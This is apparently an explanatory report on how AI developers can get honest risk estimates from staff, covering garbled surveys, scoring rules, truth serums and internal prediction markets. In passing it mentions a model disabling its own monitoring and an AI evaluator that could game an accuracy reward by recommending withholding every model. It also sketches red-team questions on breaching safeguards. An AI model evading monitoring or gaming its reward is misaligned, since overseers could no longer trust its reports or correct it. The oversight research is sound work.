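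The experiment is weaker evidence about AI developers. A researcher at an AI company can probably find another job more easily than a garment worker can, so fear may suppress fewer warnings. Garment workers also know whether a supervisor hit them, whereas a risk estimate is a judgement that can be sincerely wrong, and garbling cannot correct that error. Garbling, like anonymity, doesn't change how owning shares affects an employee's answers.

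### What the company gives up

A company that garbles its survey cannot ask the people who said "yes" to explain their answers. The Bangladesh researchers asked workers who reported harassment when questioned directly whether they had also complained inside the factory, but could not ask this in the garbled groups. For an AI developer, the explanation may matter more than the count, because a statement such as "I saw the model disable its own monitoring on Tuesday" gives the company something to investigate.

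The company also cannot give more weight to the people who know most. It could survey its four biology specialists separately, but a garbled survey of four people has a standard error of 0.30. And it cannot track whose estimates prove accurate if it never learns who gave them.

Garbling needs a yes-or-no question, so the company loses the percentages that distinguish a 1% risk from a 45% risk. It could ask whether each employee puts the risk above 1%, above 5% and above 20%. But if the software garbled each answer separately, someone who answered "no" to all three questions would have less than a 1% chance of being recorded as answering "yes" to all three. In the earlier example, three recorded "yes" answers would be real with a probability of about 97%, compared with 56% for a single question. To avoid exposing employees' answers this way, the software should make one random draw per person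 and apply it to every answer.

People who answer anonymously may take less care, because a bad answer can't hurt their reputation. If one person in ten picks yes or no at random, a belief that 2% of staff hold will appear to have 6.8% support. Groups can also coordinate to skew the result. In a survey of 16 people, three who agree to give the same false answer can shift the share of "yes" answers by 19 percentage points in either direction.

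Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of false reports among workers with at least eight years of schooling, who could become supervisors and so had more to gain from damaging one. Garbling did not consistently have a larger effect on them than on other workers. But in that experiment a "yes" only added to an overall total. An AI developer's staff would have more reason to lie if a few extra "yes" answers could shelve a rival team's model. Boudreau and colleagues recommend mild responses to noisy reports, partly because these give malicious people less to gain. An AI developer could run further tests if the count is high.

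### Pseudonyms, custodians and anonymous messages

A company that surveys its staff anonymously might try to recover some of the information it loses by using persistent pseudonyms. Each employee draws a random code that nobody else knows and uses it in every survey. The company can then see, for example, that "K417" gave accurate estimates on the last six models, without knowing who K417 is.

A manager can use each survey to help work out who is behind each code. If 16 staff each take part in 80% of surveys, and the manager knows from holidays and travel who missed which one, about four in five of the staff will have a unique attendance pattern after ten surveys. The manager could match each of these patterns to a code and read everything that person had submitted. A company can limit the damage by issuing new codes every few surveys, but then each record is too short to judge accuracy well.

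Alternatively, a custodian outside the company, perhaps a university institute, could collect the answers and pass on only totals. It could also weight answers by expertise, ask follow-up questions and track each person's accuracy. For employees, however, this is still a confidential survey. They must trust the custodian to keep their answers confidential, even though the company pays the custodian and may decide whether to renew its contract. Custodians also make mistakes, as the interviewer in Bangladesh did.

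Several custodians can compute a survey's results together without any of them seeing an individual answer. Feigenbaum, Pinkas and colleagues built such a system in *Secure computation of surveys*, using a survey of computer science salaries as their example. In a simple version, an employee who wants to report 5% sends the number 83 to one custodian and −78 to another. Each custodian adds up the numbers it receives and publishes only the total. The two totals add up to the sum of all the estimates, and nobody can recover the 5% unless the custodians collude. The company gets a trustworthy average but again cannot ask any employee what they saw.

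Anonymous two-way messaging deals with that problem more directly. The company sends a question to the unnamed author of an answer, who can reply or ignore it. "Did you really mean that?" is easier to ignore when the sender doesn't know who is receiving it. But useful replies tend to be specific, and a reply about a test that three people ran narrows the author down to three. Messaging also undermines garbling if the company writes only to people with a recorded "yes", because only those who really said it will have something to explain. To avoid this, the company would have to send everyone the same question, such as "What is the most worrying thing you have seen the model do?"

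The best method depends mostly on how many people a developer can ask. With 400 technical staff, a garbled question such as "Do you put the risk at 5% or more?" has an error of about three percentage points and lets each person plausibly deny their recorded answer. With 16 specialists, having an outside custodian ask all of them for percentages and reasons would be more useful than garbling, although they would have to trust the custodian with their names.

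## Paying people for accurate estimates

Anonymity and garbling do not remove an employee's own stake in the release decision. A company that knows who gave each estimate can instead pay for accuracy, so that an honest answer earns the employee the most. This works well if everyone soon sees whether the predicted event happened and the forecaster has no interest in how others use the forecast. Neither condition holds for a release decision, because the employee has a stake in it and a company that withholds a model never learns what the model would have done.

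### How the Brier score rewards the true belief

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a person with no other stake expects to earn most by reporting the true belief. The best known is the Brier score, or quadratic score. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The company pays a fixed fee minus A(r − x)², where r is the reported probability and A is a sum of money that sets the scale. An employee who believes the probability is p expects to lose

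A[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = A(r − p)² + A·p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the employee loses least by telling the truth. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) adds that under this rule a report nearer the true belief always earns more on average than one further away.

Companies need a strictly proper rule, under which every lie earns less than the truth. A rule is proper as long as no lie earns more than the truth, and Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert $5 whatever happens meets that standard.

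The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It adds A·ln(r) to the fee if the event happens and A·ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Both logarithms are negative, so they reduce the fee. The slope of the expected score is proportional to p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r equals p.

The two rules differ most for rare events. The table shows what an employee expects to lose by understating a probability by 0.9 percentage points when A is $10,000.

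| True belief | Report | Expected loss, Brier score | Expected loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.1% | $0.81 | $1.62 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $0.81 | $141 |

The Brier score penalises reporting a 1% risk as 0.1% no more than it penalises a trivial error near 50%. The logarithmic score penalises that understatement heavily, which is what a company wants for catastrophic risks. But under the logarithmic score, anyone who reports 0% for an event that then happens owes an infinite sum, so the company would have to set a lowest permitted answer, such as 0.01%.

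Both proofs assume that the employee cares only about the average payment. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to question experts, notes that choosing a rule to fit an expert's attitude to risk is difficult in practice. Suppose an employee values money by its square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good, and the company pays a maximum sum times 1 − (r − x)². An employee who believes the risk is 5% would then do best to report 10.5%, because the higher figure lowers the payment only slightly if nothing happens and raises it much more if something does. The company can avoid this by using the rule to set the employee's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of a sum of money, since everyone who wants the prize wants the best chance of winning it.

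### Outbidding the stake

Suppose a delay costs an employee $50,000, and each extra percentage point of stated risk makes a delay two points more likely. Each point then costs the employee $1,000, or $100,000 per unit of probability. The earlier formula for how far a report falls below the belief applies here, with A in place of the personal cost of lying:

shift = 100,000 / (2A)

To hold the shift to one percentage point, A must be $5 million.

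An honest employee who reports 5% would lose $12,500 if no accident happened and about $4.5 million if one did. Few employees could pay the larger sum. The company could avoid this debt by adding $5 million to the payment whenever an accident happens. The employee would get that money whatever they reported, so it wouldn't change which report is best for them. They would then pay $12,500 if no accident happened and receive $487,500 if one did.

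That arrangement gives an evaluator a reason to welcome a disaster. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) cites research on forecasters who can influence the event they forecast, such as employees who bet on a product's launch date and can delay it. A serious enough accident might also put the company out of business, leaving it unable to pay anyone.

The logarithmic score needs less money for rare risks. For an employee who believes the risk is 5%, a scale of about $384,000 limits the shift to one percentage point. The shift shrinks as the believed risk gets smaller. At that scale, someone who believes 1% reports 0.8%, whereas under the $5 million Brier score they report zero. For a belief of 50%, the logarithmic scale would have to be about $2.5 million to keep the shift to one point.

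All these figures assume that each extra point makes a delay only slightly more likely. If one employee's estimate decides whether the release is delayed and the company has a known cutoff, as in the earlier threshold example, the employee could still gain under a $5 million Brier scale by understating the risk by up to ten points to avoid the $50,000 loss. Limiting the distortion to one point would take a $500 million scale. Boutilier shows that a company can save money by making the penalty for misreporting steep only near its cutoffs. The company can also keep the cutoffs secret, which weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

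Small accuracy payments may do harm if they make people treat honesty as a business matter. Suppose an employee's dislike of lying is worth $1 million in the formula, and an accuracy payment with a scale of $100,000 halves it. The total falls to $600,000, and the shift grows from 5 points to 8.3. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, doubt that this happens often. They favour the view that rewards strengthen people's own motivation when seen as honouring an achievement.

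### Cancelling the stake

Trying to outbid a $50,000 stake is wasteful, because the company could simply remove it. Boutilier's compensation rules do this by subtracting from the accuracy payment whatever the employee gains from the company's decision, or adding whatever the employee loses:

payment = accuracy score − employee's gain from the decision

The employee's payment and gain then add up to just the accuracy score. In Boutilier's example of the forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall, the mayor would deduct the forecaster's benefit from the fee whenever she rented the hall. An AI developer would add $50,000 to the employee's pay whenever it delayed the model. A modest accuracy bonus would then be enough, because the employee would have no competing financial incentive.

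Boutilier proves that every proper payment for an expert with a known stake is a proper accuracy score minus that stake. The company can choose any proper score, but it has to deduct the stake exactly, so it has to know what each employee gains or loses under every decision and outcome. It doesn't have to reveal its release policy in advance, as long as employees can check afterwards what it decided.

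Compensation still helps when the company knows an employee's loss only approximately. Suppose the company adds $50,000 for a delay, but the employee's true loss is somewhere between $40,000 and $60,000. At most a fifth of the original stake remains, and a Brier scale of $1 million limits the distortion to one point. The direction of the error is harder to predict, because an employee who loses only $40,000 now gains $10,000 from a delay and has a reason to overstate the risk. More generally, Boutilier shows that if the company knows each gain or loss to within a range of width δ, and always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle, no employee can gain more than δ by misreporting.

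The company knows how many shares each employee owns but has to estimate how far a delay would move the share price. Using the earlier figures for Anthropic, a 1% fall would cost the average employee $440,000. Compensating 16 specialists would cost about $7 million per delay, and compensating all 5,300 employees about $2.3 billion. The company can't rely on employees to state their own losses, since a bigger claim would bring a bigger payment. It can hardly work out what payment would offset a manager's displeasure or an employee's loyalty to the team that built the model.

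Employees may also refuse to give an estimate. Someone who expects leaders to release the model if nobody objects may prefer silence to being paid for an honest answer. To prevent this, the company might have to pay as much as the largest difference its decision could make to the employee, although Boutilier notes that managers can require a forecast instead. He recommends choosing experts who want the same outcome as the company or who have little at stake, which is another reason to pay evaluators in cash.

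Another limit of compensation rules is that if a developer withholds a model, nobody sees whether it would have caused an accident. Boutilier assumes that the decision maker sees the outcome whatever she decides, as a mayor sees whether it rains.

### When the company withholds the model

This missing-outcome problem gives even people with no stake in the decision a reason to lie. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using markets to compare possible decisions, suggested cancelling all payments on the options the decision maker rejects. Chen and colleagues show how this fails, using the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power.

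The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast for whichever investment it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a unit for correcting the solar forecast.

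When risk estimates affect release, staff's incentive to answer honestly depends heavily on what the company pays them if it withholds the model. Suppose the company releases any model with a stated risk of up to 5% and then pays $10,000 × [1 − (r − x)²], but pays a flat fee if it withholds the model.

| Fee for a withheld model | Effect on reports |
|---|---|
| $0 | Someone who believes 10% reports 5% and expects $9,075 instead of nothing |
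| $10,000 | Someone who believes 2% reports a figure above 5% and gets $10,000 instead of an expected $9,804 |
| $9,525 | Nobody gains by misreporting |

The last fee works because it equals the expected payment to someone who believes the risk is exactly 5%. People who believe the risk is lower expect to earn more from a release, and people who believe it is higher expect to earn less. But every report above 5% pays the same $9,525, so an employee who believes 60% has no reason to say 60% rather than 6%. The difference matters because the company might add a safeguard and try again at 6% but abandon the model at 60%.

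No payment formula can close this gap if the company decides by a fixed rule. Chen and Kash report that Othman and Sandholm proved that no such rule has a strictly proper score. Othman and Sandholm settled for a weaker standard, under which an expert loses by misstating the chances of the chosen option but not of the rejected ones. For a company that always picks the option most likely to succeed, their formula pays 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure, where p is the stated chance of success. An honest expert's expected payment is p², which is larger for better options. In the energy example, the expert can expect 0.16 from being honest about wind and 0.11 from the lie that leads to solar. But Othman and Sandholm found that this approach fails when several experts take turns revising a shared forecast.

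Chen and Kash get full honesty by making the decision partly random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the company divides the part of the payment that depends on the outcome by that chance. If a model has a 1% chance of release, this part is 100 times as large when the model is released, so its average is the same as if release were certain. An employee then has a reason to be accurate even about a model that the company will almost certainly withhold.

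For severe risks, this would mean deliberately releasing models that the company believes are dangerous. Suppose staff put a 20% chance on a model causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. Releasing such models one time in 100 would kill an average of 20 people per model. Releasing them one time in a million would cut this to 0.002 deaths, but a $100 payment would have to become $100 million. Staff also might not believe that the company would release a model it expected to be disastrous, and then the incentive would disappear. Random choice is more defensible if the worst outcome is mild, such as when choosing which of two customer-service models to offer first.

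### Paying for a recommendation

The company could ask which option to choose instead of asking for the risks of every option. Chen and colleagues show that it can get an honest recommendation from a single expert without ever choosing at random, if it wants the best average result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what else the company can learn if it always follows the recommendation and then sees the result.

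Ordinary accuracy payments fail here because they reward experts for recommending options with predictable outcomes. If the best option has two equally likely outcomes, an expert who recommends it and forecasts it honestly expects a Brier score of 1/2. The expert could get a perfect score of 1 by recommending an option that always turns out badly and forecasting that outcome. An AI evaluator paid this way might recommend withholding every model, because it is easy to predict that a withheld model will harm nobody.

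Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the company has to give or sell the expert shares in the project's success. If the price rises with each share, the number the expert buys also shows how valuable they think the project is. Suppose each share pays between $0 and $1, depending on how well the project goes, and the company offers 1,000 of them, the first for 0.1 cents and each later one for 0.1 cents more. An expert who expects each share to pay 70 cents buys 700 and stops, because the next one costs more than they expect it to pay. If several experts take part, none of them can be allowed to bet against the project, since they could then profit from giving bad advice.

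AI developers' staff already own shares, but those shares pay according to the company's value, which leaves out most of the harm to other people. Suppose a release has a 98% chance of adding $2 billion to the value of a $50 billion company and a 2% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company and does $500 billion of damage to others. Shareholders gain $0.96 billion on average, so an employee with ordinary shares would recommend release, even though the average is a loss of about $9 billion once the damage to others is counted.

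To get the right recommendation, the company would have to give the employee a share of the total outcome, including any damage. Even a millionth would pay $2,000 if all went well and leave the employee owing $550,000 after an accident. The company also wouldn't learn whether an employee who favoured a release put the chance of disaster at 0.1% or 2%. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper rule of this kind can strictly reward honesty about the probability of a particular outcome, only about the average value of following the advice.

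A developer can avoid the problem of unobserved outcomes by paying for forecasts of something it will observe whether or not it releases the model, such as whether outside testers can get the model to complete a specified attack in a sealed computer system within a month. Internal prediction markets often use such questions. However, no sealed test can settle whether a public release would have led to a disaster.

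### Bayesian truth serum

When the true answer to a question won't be known soon, a company can score each person's answer against other people's answers. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the best-known method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, each person states their own belief and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method works only for answers in categories, so an employee could say whether the risk is above 5% but couldn't enter an exact figure such as 3.7%.

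An answer gets a high information score if it is more common than people predicted. The score is the natural logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its predicted share (a geometric average of everyone's predictions). If 25% of staff say "yes, the model has crossed the threshold" and the predicted share was 10%, each "yes" scores ln(0.25/0.10) = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The other 75% said "no", against a predicted 90%, so each "no" scores ln(0.75/0.90), or about −0.18. Each person also gets a prediction score, which is higher when their forecast is closer to the actual shares.

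The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An employee who believes the model is past the threshold will usually expect more colleagues to agree than an employee who doesn't. The employee who believes it will therefore think colleagues underestimate how many people will answer "yes", and will see "yes" as the answer most likely to be more common than predicted.

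Suppose 45% of staff will privately think a model is past the threshold if it is, and only 5% will if it isn't. Beforehand, everyone puts the chance that it is past the threshold at 20%. The table shows what each kind of employee expects if the group is large and everyone else is honest.

| Employee's private view | Their chance that the model is past the threshold | Share of "yes" answers they predict | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
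|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 69% | 33% | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| No | 13% | 10% | −0.54 | 0.01 |

Both do better by telling the truth, although neither will ever learn whether the model was past the threshold. The payments can also be much smaller than the $5 million Brier scale. An employee who believes "yes" loses 0.67 units of score by saying "no". If a "yes" makes a $50,000 delay two percentage points more likely, it costs the employee $1,000 on average, so paying about $1,500 per unit of score is enough to make honesty worthwhile. This small sum works because the employee can only answer "yes" or "no" and can't shade the answer by a point or two.

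The proof needs strong assumptions. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) assumes a large group, shared starting beliefs, and private clues that are independent once the true state is known. The last assumption fails when staff all rely on the same flawed test. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proposes a different payment rule, partly to avoid assuming that people who observe the same thing end up with the same beliefs. According to the paper, that assumption isn't reasonable in any known setting.

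Prelec identified two situations in which people gain little by answering honestly, according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies his method to training language models. In the first, everybody already knows roughly how the answers will divide. Staff who have seen the published results of several earlier surveys might nearly know this. In the second, people give the same answer for different reasons. A biologist who says "yes" because of a laboratory result and a programmer who says "yes" because of the model's coding may have quite different ideas of how many colleagues agree.

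John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tested the method in an anonymous survey that asked research psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, such as leaving out results that didn't fit. Some participants learned that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on their truth-serum score. That group admitted to more of these practices than the control group, and the difference tended to be larger for the ones that psychologists consider harder to defend.

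The result suggests that the method can get people to give answers they would rather hide, even when the money goes to somebody else. But nobody could check the admissions, so the higher figures are only presumably closer to the truth. The psychologists were also reporting their own past conduct, which they knew, and none of them stood to lose $50,000 if many colleagues confessed. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of surveys about what people would choose or pay, cites an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) in which the truth serum worked better than a solemn oath.

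### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues recommend a simpler method, reciprocal scoring, for risks that may not materialise for decades. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to teams and pay each team for predicting another team's median estimate. If one team predicts 5% and the other team's median is 4%, the first team is off by one percentage point and learns this within days. Karger and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, people forecasting each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people forecasting the event.

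Unlike the truth serum, the method accepts exact percentages. It can also compare decisions the company will never take. Two teams could each estimate the chance of disaster if the company released a model today, with and without an extra safeguard, and predict the other team's figures. If both estimate about 2% without it and 0.5% with it, then by their estimates the safeguard lowers the risk by about 1.5 percentage points.

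The method's weakness is that it rewards people for predicting the typical opinion. Suppose an evaluator has seen a test that raises their own estimate to 20%, while the other team hasn't seen it and will probably settle on 3%. The evaluator can expect to earn the most by predicting 3%. Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's, so the company could see the gap and ask about it. Sharing all the evidence before anyone answers would narrow the gap.

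Karger and colleagues also warn that the rules have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing. If both teams know that an earlier survey produced 3%, they can score perfectly by repeating that figure without opening a test report. Even teams that work hard may agree because they share a misconception.

### Collusion, small groups and a shared stake

Employees who agree in advance on their answers can defeat the truth serum while losing little or no money. In the example with 25% "yes" answers, the average information score is 0.09 and the average prediction score is −0.09. If the company gives the two scores equal weight, they add up to zero across the group. If all the staff agree to answer "no" and to predict that everyone will, they also get zero, so as a group they lose nothing and avoid a delay that would cost each of them $50,000.

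The company can make honesty more profitable for the group by giving the information score more weight. But in the example with the 5% and 45% shares, doubling that weight adds only 0.07 per person on average, or about $100 at $1,500 per unit, which is small next to a shared $50,000.

An agreement of this kind is fragile if nobody can tell who broke it. Suppose 16 people promise to say "no" and each predicts that only 0.1% will say "yes". If one of them secretly says "yes", that person gets an information score of about 4.1, worth $6,200. But in a group this small, colleagues may guess who it was.

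Small groups also make the payments erratic. If 16 people predict that 10% will say "yes", each "yes" scores −0.47 when one person says it, 0.22 when two do and 0.63 when three do, so a single colleague who misreads the question can turn a penalty into a reward. If only one specialist understands a particular danger and rightly expects nobody else to say "yes", that specialist would score higher by saying "no".

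A stake that everyone shares is harder to detect than an agreement, because it distorts the answers without anyone having to discuss them. Suppose the payments are too small to outweigh the stake, half of those who believe "yes" say "no", and everybody expects this. The actual share of "yes" answers falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the predicted share falls from 10% to 5%. A "yes" still scores ln 2.5, so the scores don't show that half of the warnings are missing.

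Reciprocal scoring can reinforce the same distortion. If staff believe the risk is 5% but know that their colleagues usually report 2%, the most profitable prediction is 2%. The company could instead pay its staff to predict the median estimate of an outside team whose members own no shares and have no career at the company. Staff who shaded their estimates would then earn less. The outsiders would need the same test results as staff and enough time with the model to form a view, and a developer may hesitate to give them details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

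## Internal prediction markets and forecasting questions

A company can also pay its staff for accuracy through a prediction market, where they trade contracts that pay out if a specified event happens. The price of a contract serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. Several large companies have run such markets on their own sales and deadlines, so there is more field evidence about them than about the truth serum or reciprocal scoring. But like a scoring rule, a market works only for events that somebody will soon observe. A trader who owns shares in the company may also gain more from a misleading price than from an accurate one.

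### How a trade changes the probability

Suppose a company opens a market on whether outside testers will get a new model to break into a practice computer network this month. A "yes" contract pays $1 if they succeed and nothing if they fail. The price is 10 cents, which corresponds to a 10% chance. An employee who believes the chance is 20% expects each contract to be worth 20 cents, so they buy until their purchases push the price up to 20 cents.

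Some markets match each buyer with a seller. In others, software takes the other side of every trade and adjusts the price by a formula. Robin Hanson designed the most common formula, under which buying n contracts multiplies the odds of the event by e^(n/b). The company chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. With b at 100, moving the price from 10% to 20% takes 81 contracts and costs 100 × ln(0.90/0.80), or $11.78.

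| Price at which the employee stops | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if the testers succeed | Expected profit at a 20% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 46 | $5.72 | $40.55 | $3.54 |
| 20% | 81 | $11.78 | $69.31 | $4.44 |
| 25% | 110 | $18.23 | $91.63 | $3.74 |

The employee expects to earn the most by moving the price to exactly the probability they believe. This is a form of the logarithmic score in which each trader earns the improvement in score over the price before their trade. The company covers the cost, which can't exceed $230 in this market.

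### Sales, deadlines and car features

In 1996, Hewlett-Packard and the California Institute of Technology began testing whether markets could improve the company's sales forecasts. Quotas and budgets gave its employees reasons to hide what they knew. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes twelve forecasts over three years, one of the staff's profit-sharing bonus and the rest of product sales, mostly three months ahead. Each market divided the possible results into about ten ranges and sold shares in each. Every share in the correct range paid $1. Participants from parts of the business with different information traded anonymously for a week, at lunchtime and in the evening.

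The markets did better than Hewlett-Packard's usual methods, although twelve forecasts are a small sample. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that a related betting system beat the official sales forecast 59% of the time in a later test at the chip maker Intel.

In the largest study, *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) examined markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company they call Firm X. The details in the table come from an earlier version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013). The last row is the market's mean squared error divided by that of the company's own experts, so a figure below 1 means the market was more accurate.

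| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as user numbers and deadlines | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economic figures and commodity prices |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Rewards | $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
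| Market's error relative to experts' | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

Ford is the hardest test because it employs professionals to forecast sales and takes their figures seriously. A ratio of 0.74 means the market's typical error was about 14% smaller than theirs. But with only 78 forecasts to compare, a gap this large could be due to chance (p = 0.10). At Google and Firm X, the "expert forecasts" were the ranges and midpoints that knowledgeable staff had chosen when setting up the questions, and the staff may have put less effort into these forecasts.

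Employees trading in Google's internal prediction market were too optimistic about the company. On average, a contract on the best outcome for Google cost about 10 cents more than it proved to be worth. The excess was 24 cents for contracts on whether projects would finish on time, while traders were too pessimistic about outside news. Employees were therefore most optimistic about results under their own control, which suggests that a market on whether a developer's own safeguards will hold may also be too optimistic.

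Cowgill and Zitzewitz found evidence of both stages of distortion. Staff on a project and their friends tended to bet on its success, perhaps to impress managers. But new employees were optimistic too, and after a 2% rise in Google's share price, prices for good outcomes were three or four cents higher, which looks more like mood than strategy. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) also reports strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other.

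The optimism in Google's markets was about twice its average size at the start of the study and had essentially disappeared by the end. Experienced traders bet against the biases, and traders who did badly were more likely to stop trading. A developer that opened a market for a week before each release would give its staff much less practice.

Ford's markets on car features show how badly a market with inexperienced traders can go wrong. Traders predicted whether features would reach a set level of interest in focus groups. Features with mixed support among employees traded at middling prices but apparently never reached that level. The study covers only the first 15 days of these markets, so it doesn't show whether they would have improved.

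At Google and Firm X, events priced below 20% happened slightly more often than their prices implied. This error is small for sales forecasts, but it falls in the probability range that matters most for catastrophic risks. There may also be few people at a developer who understand a particular danger. Firm X's market worked with 57 traders, who averaged 220 trades each, but *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) found in experiments with even smaller groups that a formula for combining individual predictions performed far better than the market.

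### Why companies close accurate markets

Microsoft has used internal prediction markets to forecast software schedules. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007), a set of slides by a member of the team that ran the markets, calls these forecasts extremely accurate but gives no figures, and says there was too little data to score them properly. It also mentions that someone closed one market early, in an extreme case of a forecast undermining management. The slides are the closest first-hand account to a popular story in which a market exposed a late project before its managers would admit the delay, but they don't describe a dramatic fall in any price. Keyrock's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a trading firm's web page, makes the stronger claim that the market spotted a "doomed" project weeks early.

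The story is therefore an anecdote, but Microsoft's managers did lose interest in the markets. According to Berg, none of the early groups made markets part of their regular work. Managers saw no need for a market when a project was on time and had no time for one when it was late. Everyone could see the prices, so an unfavorable forecast could become public before management had a plan. Hanson (2007), in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, suggested that software managers give early completion dates because their bosses take these as a sign of ability, a signal that an accurate market would spoil.

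Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Executives may not want anyone to have a clear early measure of a failing project, or they may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to know. The forecast can also become inside information, and the company must then either restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early. For this reason, Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price.

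Managers don't always react this way. Google's executives had failed for six quarters to fill a senior post, and traders gave them little chance of filling it. After seeing the prices, the executives changed their plans and filled the post the next quarter.

Other markets fail because accuracy isn't what managers need most. Google closed its first market in 2011 after failing to turn it into a public product. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwarz, 2024) describes the second. Schwarz launched it in 2020, and it attracted about 15,000 traders. Most managers who forecast Google's need for data centres accepted that the market would improve their figures, but their incentives were to make the forecasting process transparent, adjustable and compatible with other systems. Schwarz also ran a contest on language models before ChatGPT appeared. He later regretted asking mostly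 about Google's progress, because executives needed forecasts of their competitors' progress.

### Moving the price for profit

A trader with an outside stake can accept losses in the market to influence a decision. Suppose the break-in contract is priced at 20%, which is the correct probability, and each percentage point in the price costs an employee $1,000 on average, as in the earlier example of a $50,000 delay. Pushing the price down to 10% saves the employee $10,000, while the false bets lose only $4.44 on average if b is 100.

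The usual defence is that other traders will correct the price. Anyone who believes the probability is 20% can expect to earn $4.44 by moving the price back, and when the stakes are larger, manipulators give others a reason to become informed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that this happened in public markets after apparent manipulation. Laboratory results are mixed. Manipulators did not reduce accuracy in one experiment, but in another their effect depended on how closely the traders' clues were related.

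Inside an AI developer, the people able to correct the price may have the same stake. A colleague with $50,000 at risk would give up $10,000 to earn $4.44 by correcting the price. Raising b to about 225,000 would make the ten-point push unprofitable, but the employee would still gain by pushing the price to about 15%. The company could also lose up to $360,000 on the market. Admitting traders who own no shares would be cheaper, if the company can trust them with the test results.

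### Questions that resolve within weeks

Nobody can settle a contract on "Is this model dangerous?" Karger and colleagues describe a tradeoff between rigour and relevance. Questions with clear early answers may have little bearing on the eventual risk, while the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve. They recommend using several early indicators that are each closely related to the long-run danger but not to one another.

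They suggest using an evidence ratio to choose between candidate questions. A panel estimates the long-run risk twice, once assuming that the answer to the short question will be "yes" and once assuming "no". The ratio is the gap between the two average estimates divided by the typical spread of opinion within each set of estimates (plus a small constant, which this example ignores). Suppose panellists put the chance of a serious accident at 8% if the testers break into the network and 2% if they don't, with a spread of two points in both cases. The ratio is then 3. For a question about whether the model will top a popular chatbot ranking, the averages might be 4% and 3.5%, which with the same spread gives a ratio of 0.25.

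A high ratio shows only that panellists believe the two events are linked, and they may all be wrong. The early event must also be reasonably likely. A "yes" to a question about a near-impossible disaster could change everyone's mind, but the answer will almost certainly be "no".

The following question tests what a model can do.

> Will the model take control of the practice network in at least 3 of 10 attempts by February 26, 2027? The outside testers receive the model without safeguards on February 1. In each attempt, it has 48 hours and no human help, and it succeeds if it copies a secret file from the central server. The testers' written log determines the answer. If fewer than three attempts have succeeded by the deadline and the testers have not finished all ten, the company cancels the question and refunds all trades. The testers may not trade.

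A practice network has no security staff to notice an intruder, so a "yes" may overstate the danger to a real company. A "no" may mean only that the testers needed more than four weeks to learn how to use the model well. Neither answer covers biology or any other kind of harm.

A company also needs to know whether its safeguards work.

> Will anyone defeat the model's biology safeguards between March 1 and March 21, 2027? The company gives 50 outside specialists the model with its release safeguards and offers $20,000 for the first successful method. A method succeeds if it produces usable answers to at least 8 of 10 secret test questions. Two outside biologists grade the answers without seeing the market price, and a third settles any disagreement. The answer is "no" if nobody has submitted a successful method by midnight UTC on March 21. The specialists and graders may not trade.

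This misses attackers who spend longer than three weeks or would rather keep a method than sell it for $20,000. It also doesn't show whether the answers would enable anyone to build a weapon, since a person with good instructions can still fail in the laboratory.

### Questions that depend on the release

A conditional question asks how likely an event is if the company takes a particular decision. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five things the wording must specify: the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people covered, and the part the model must have played. Its example concerns a biological incident that kills at least a million people within about a year of a model's release. The question after it uses a lower threshold and a shorter deadline.

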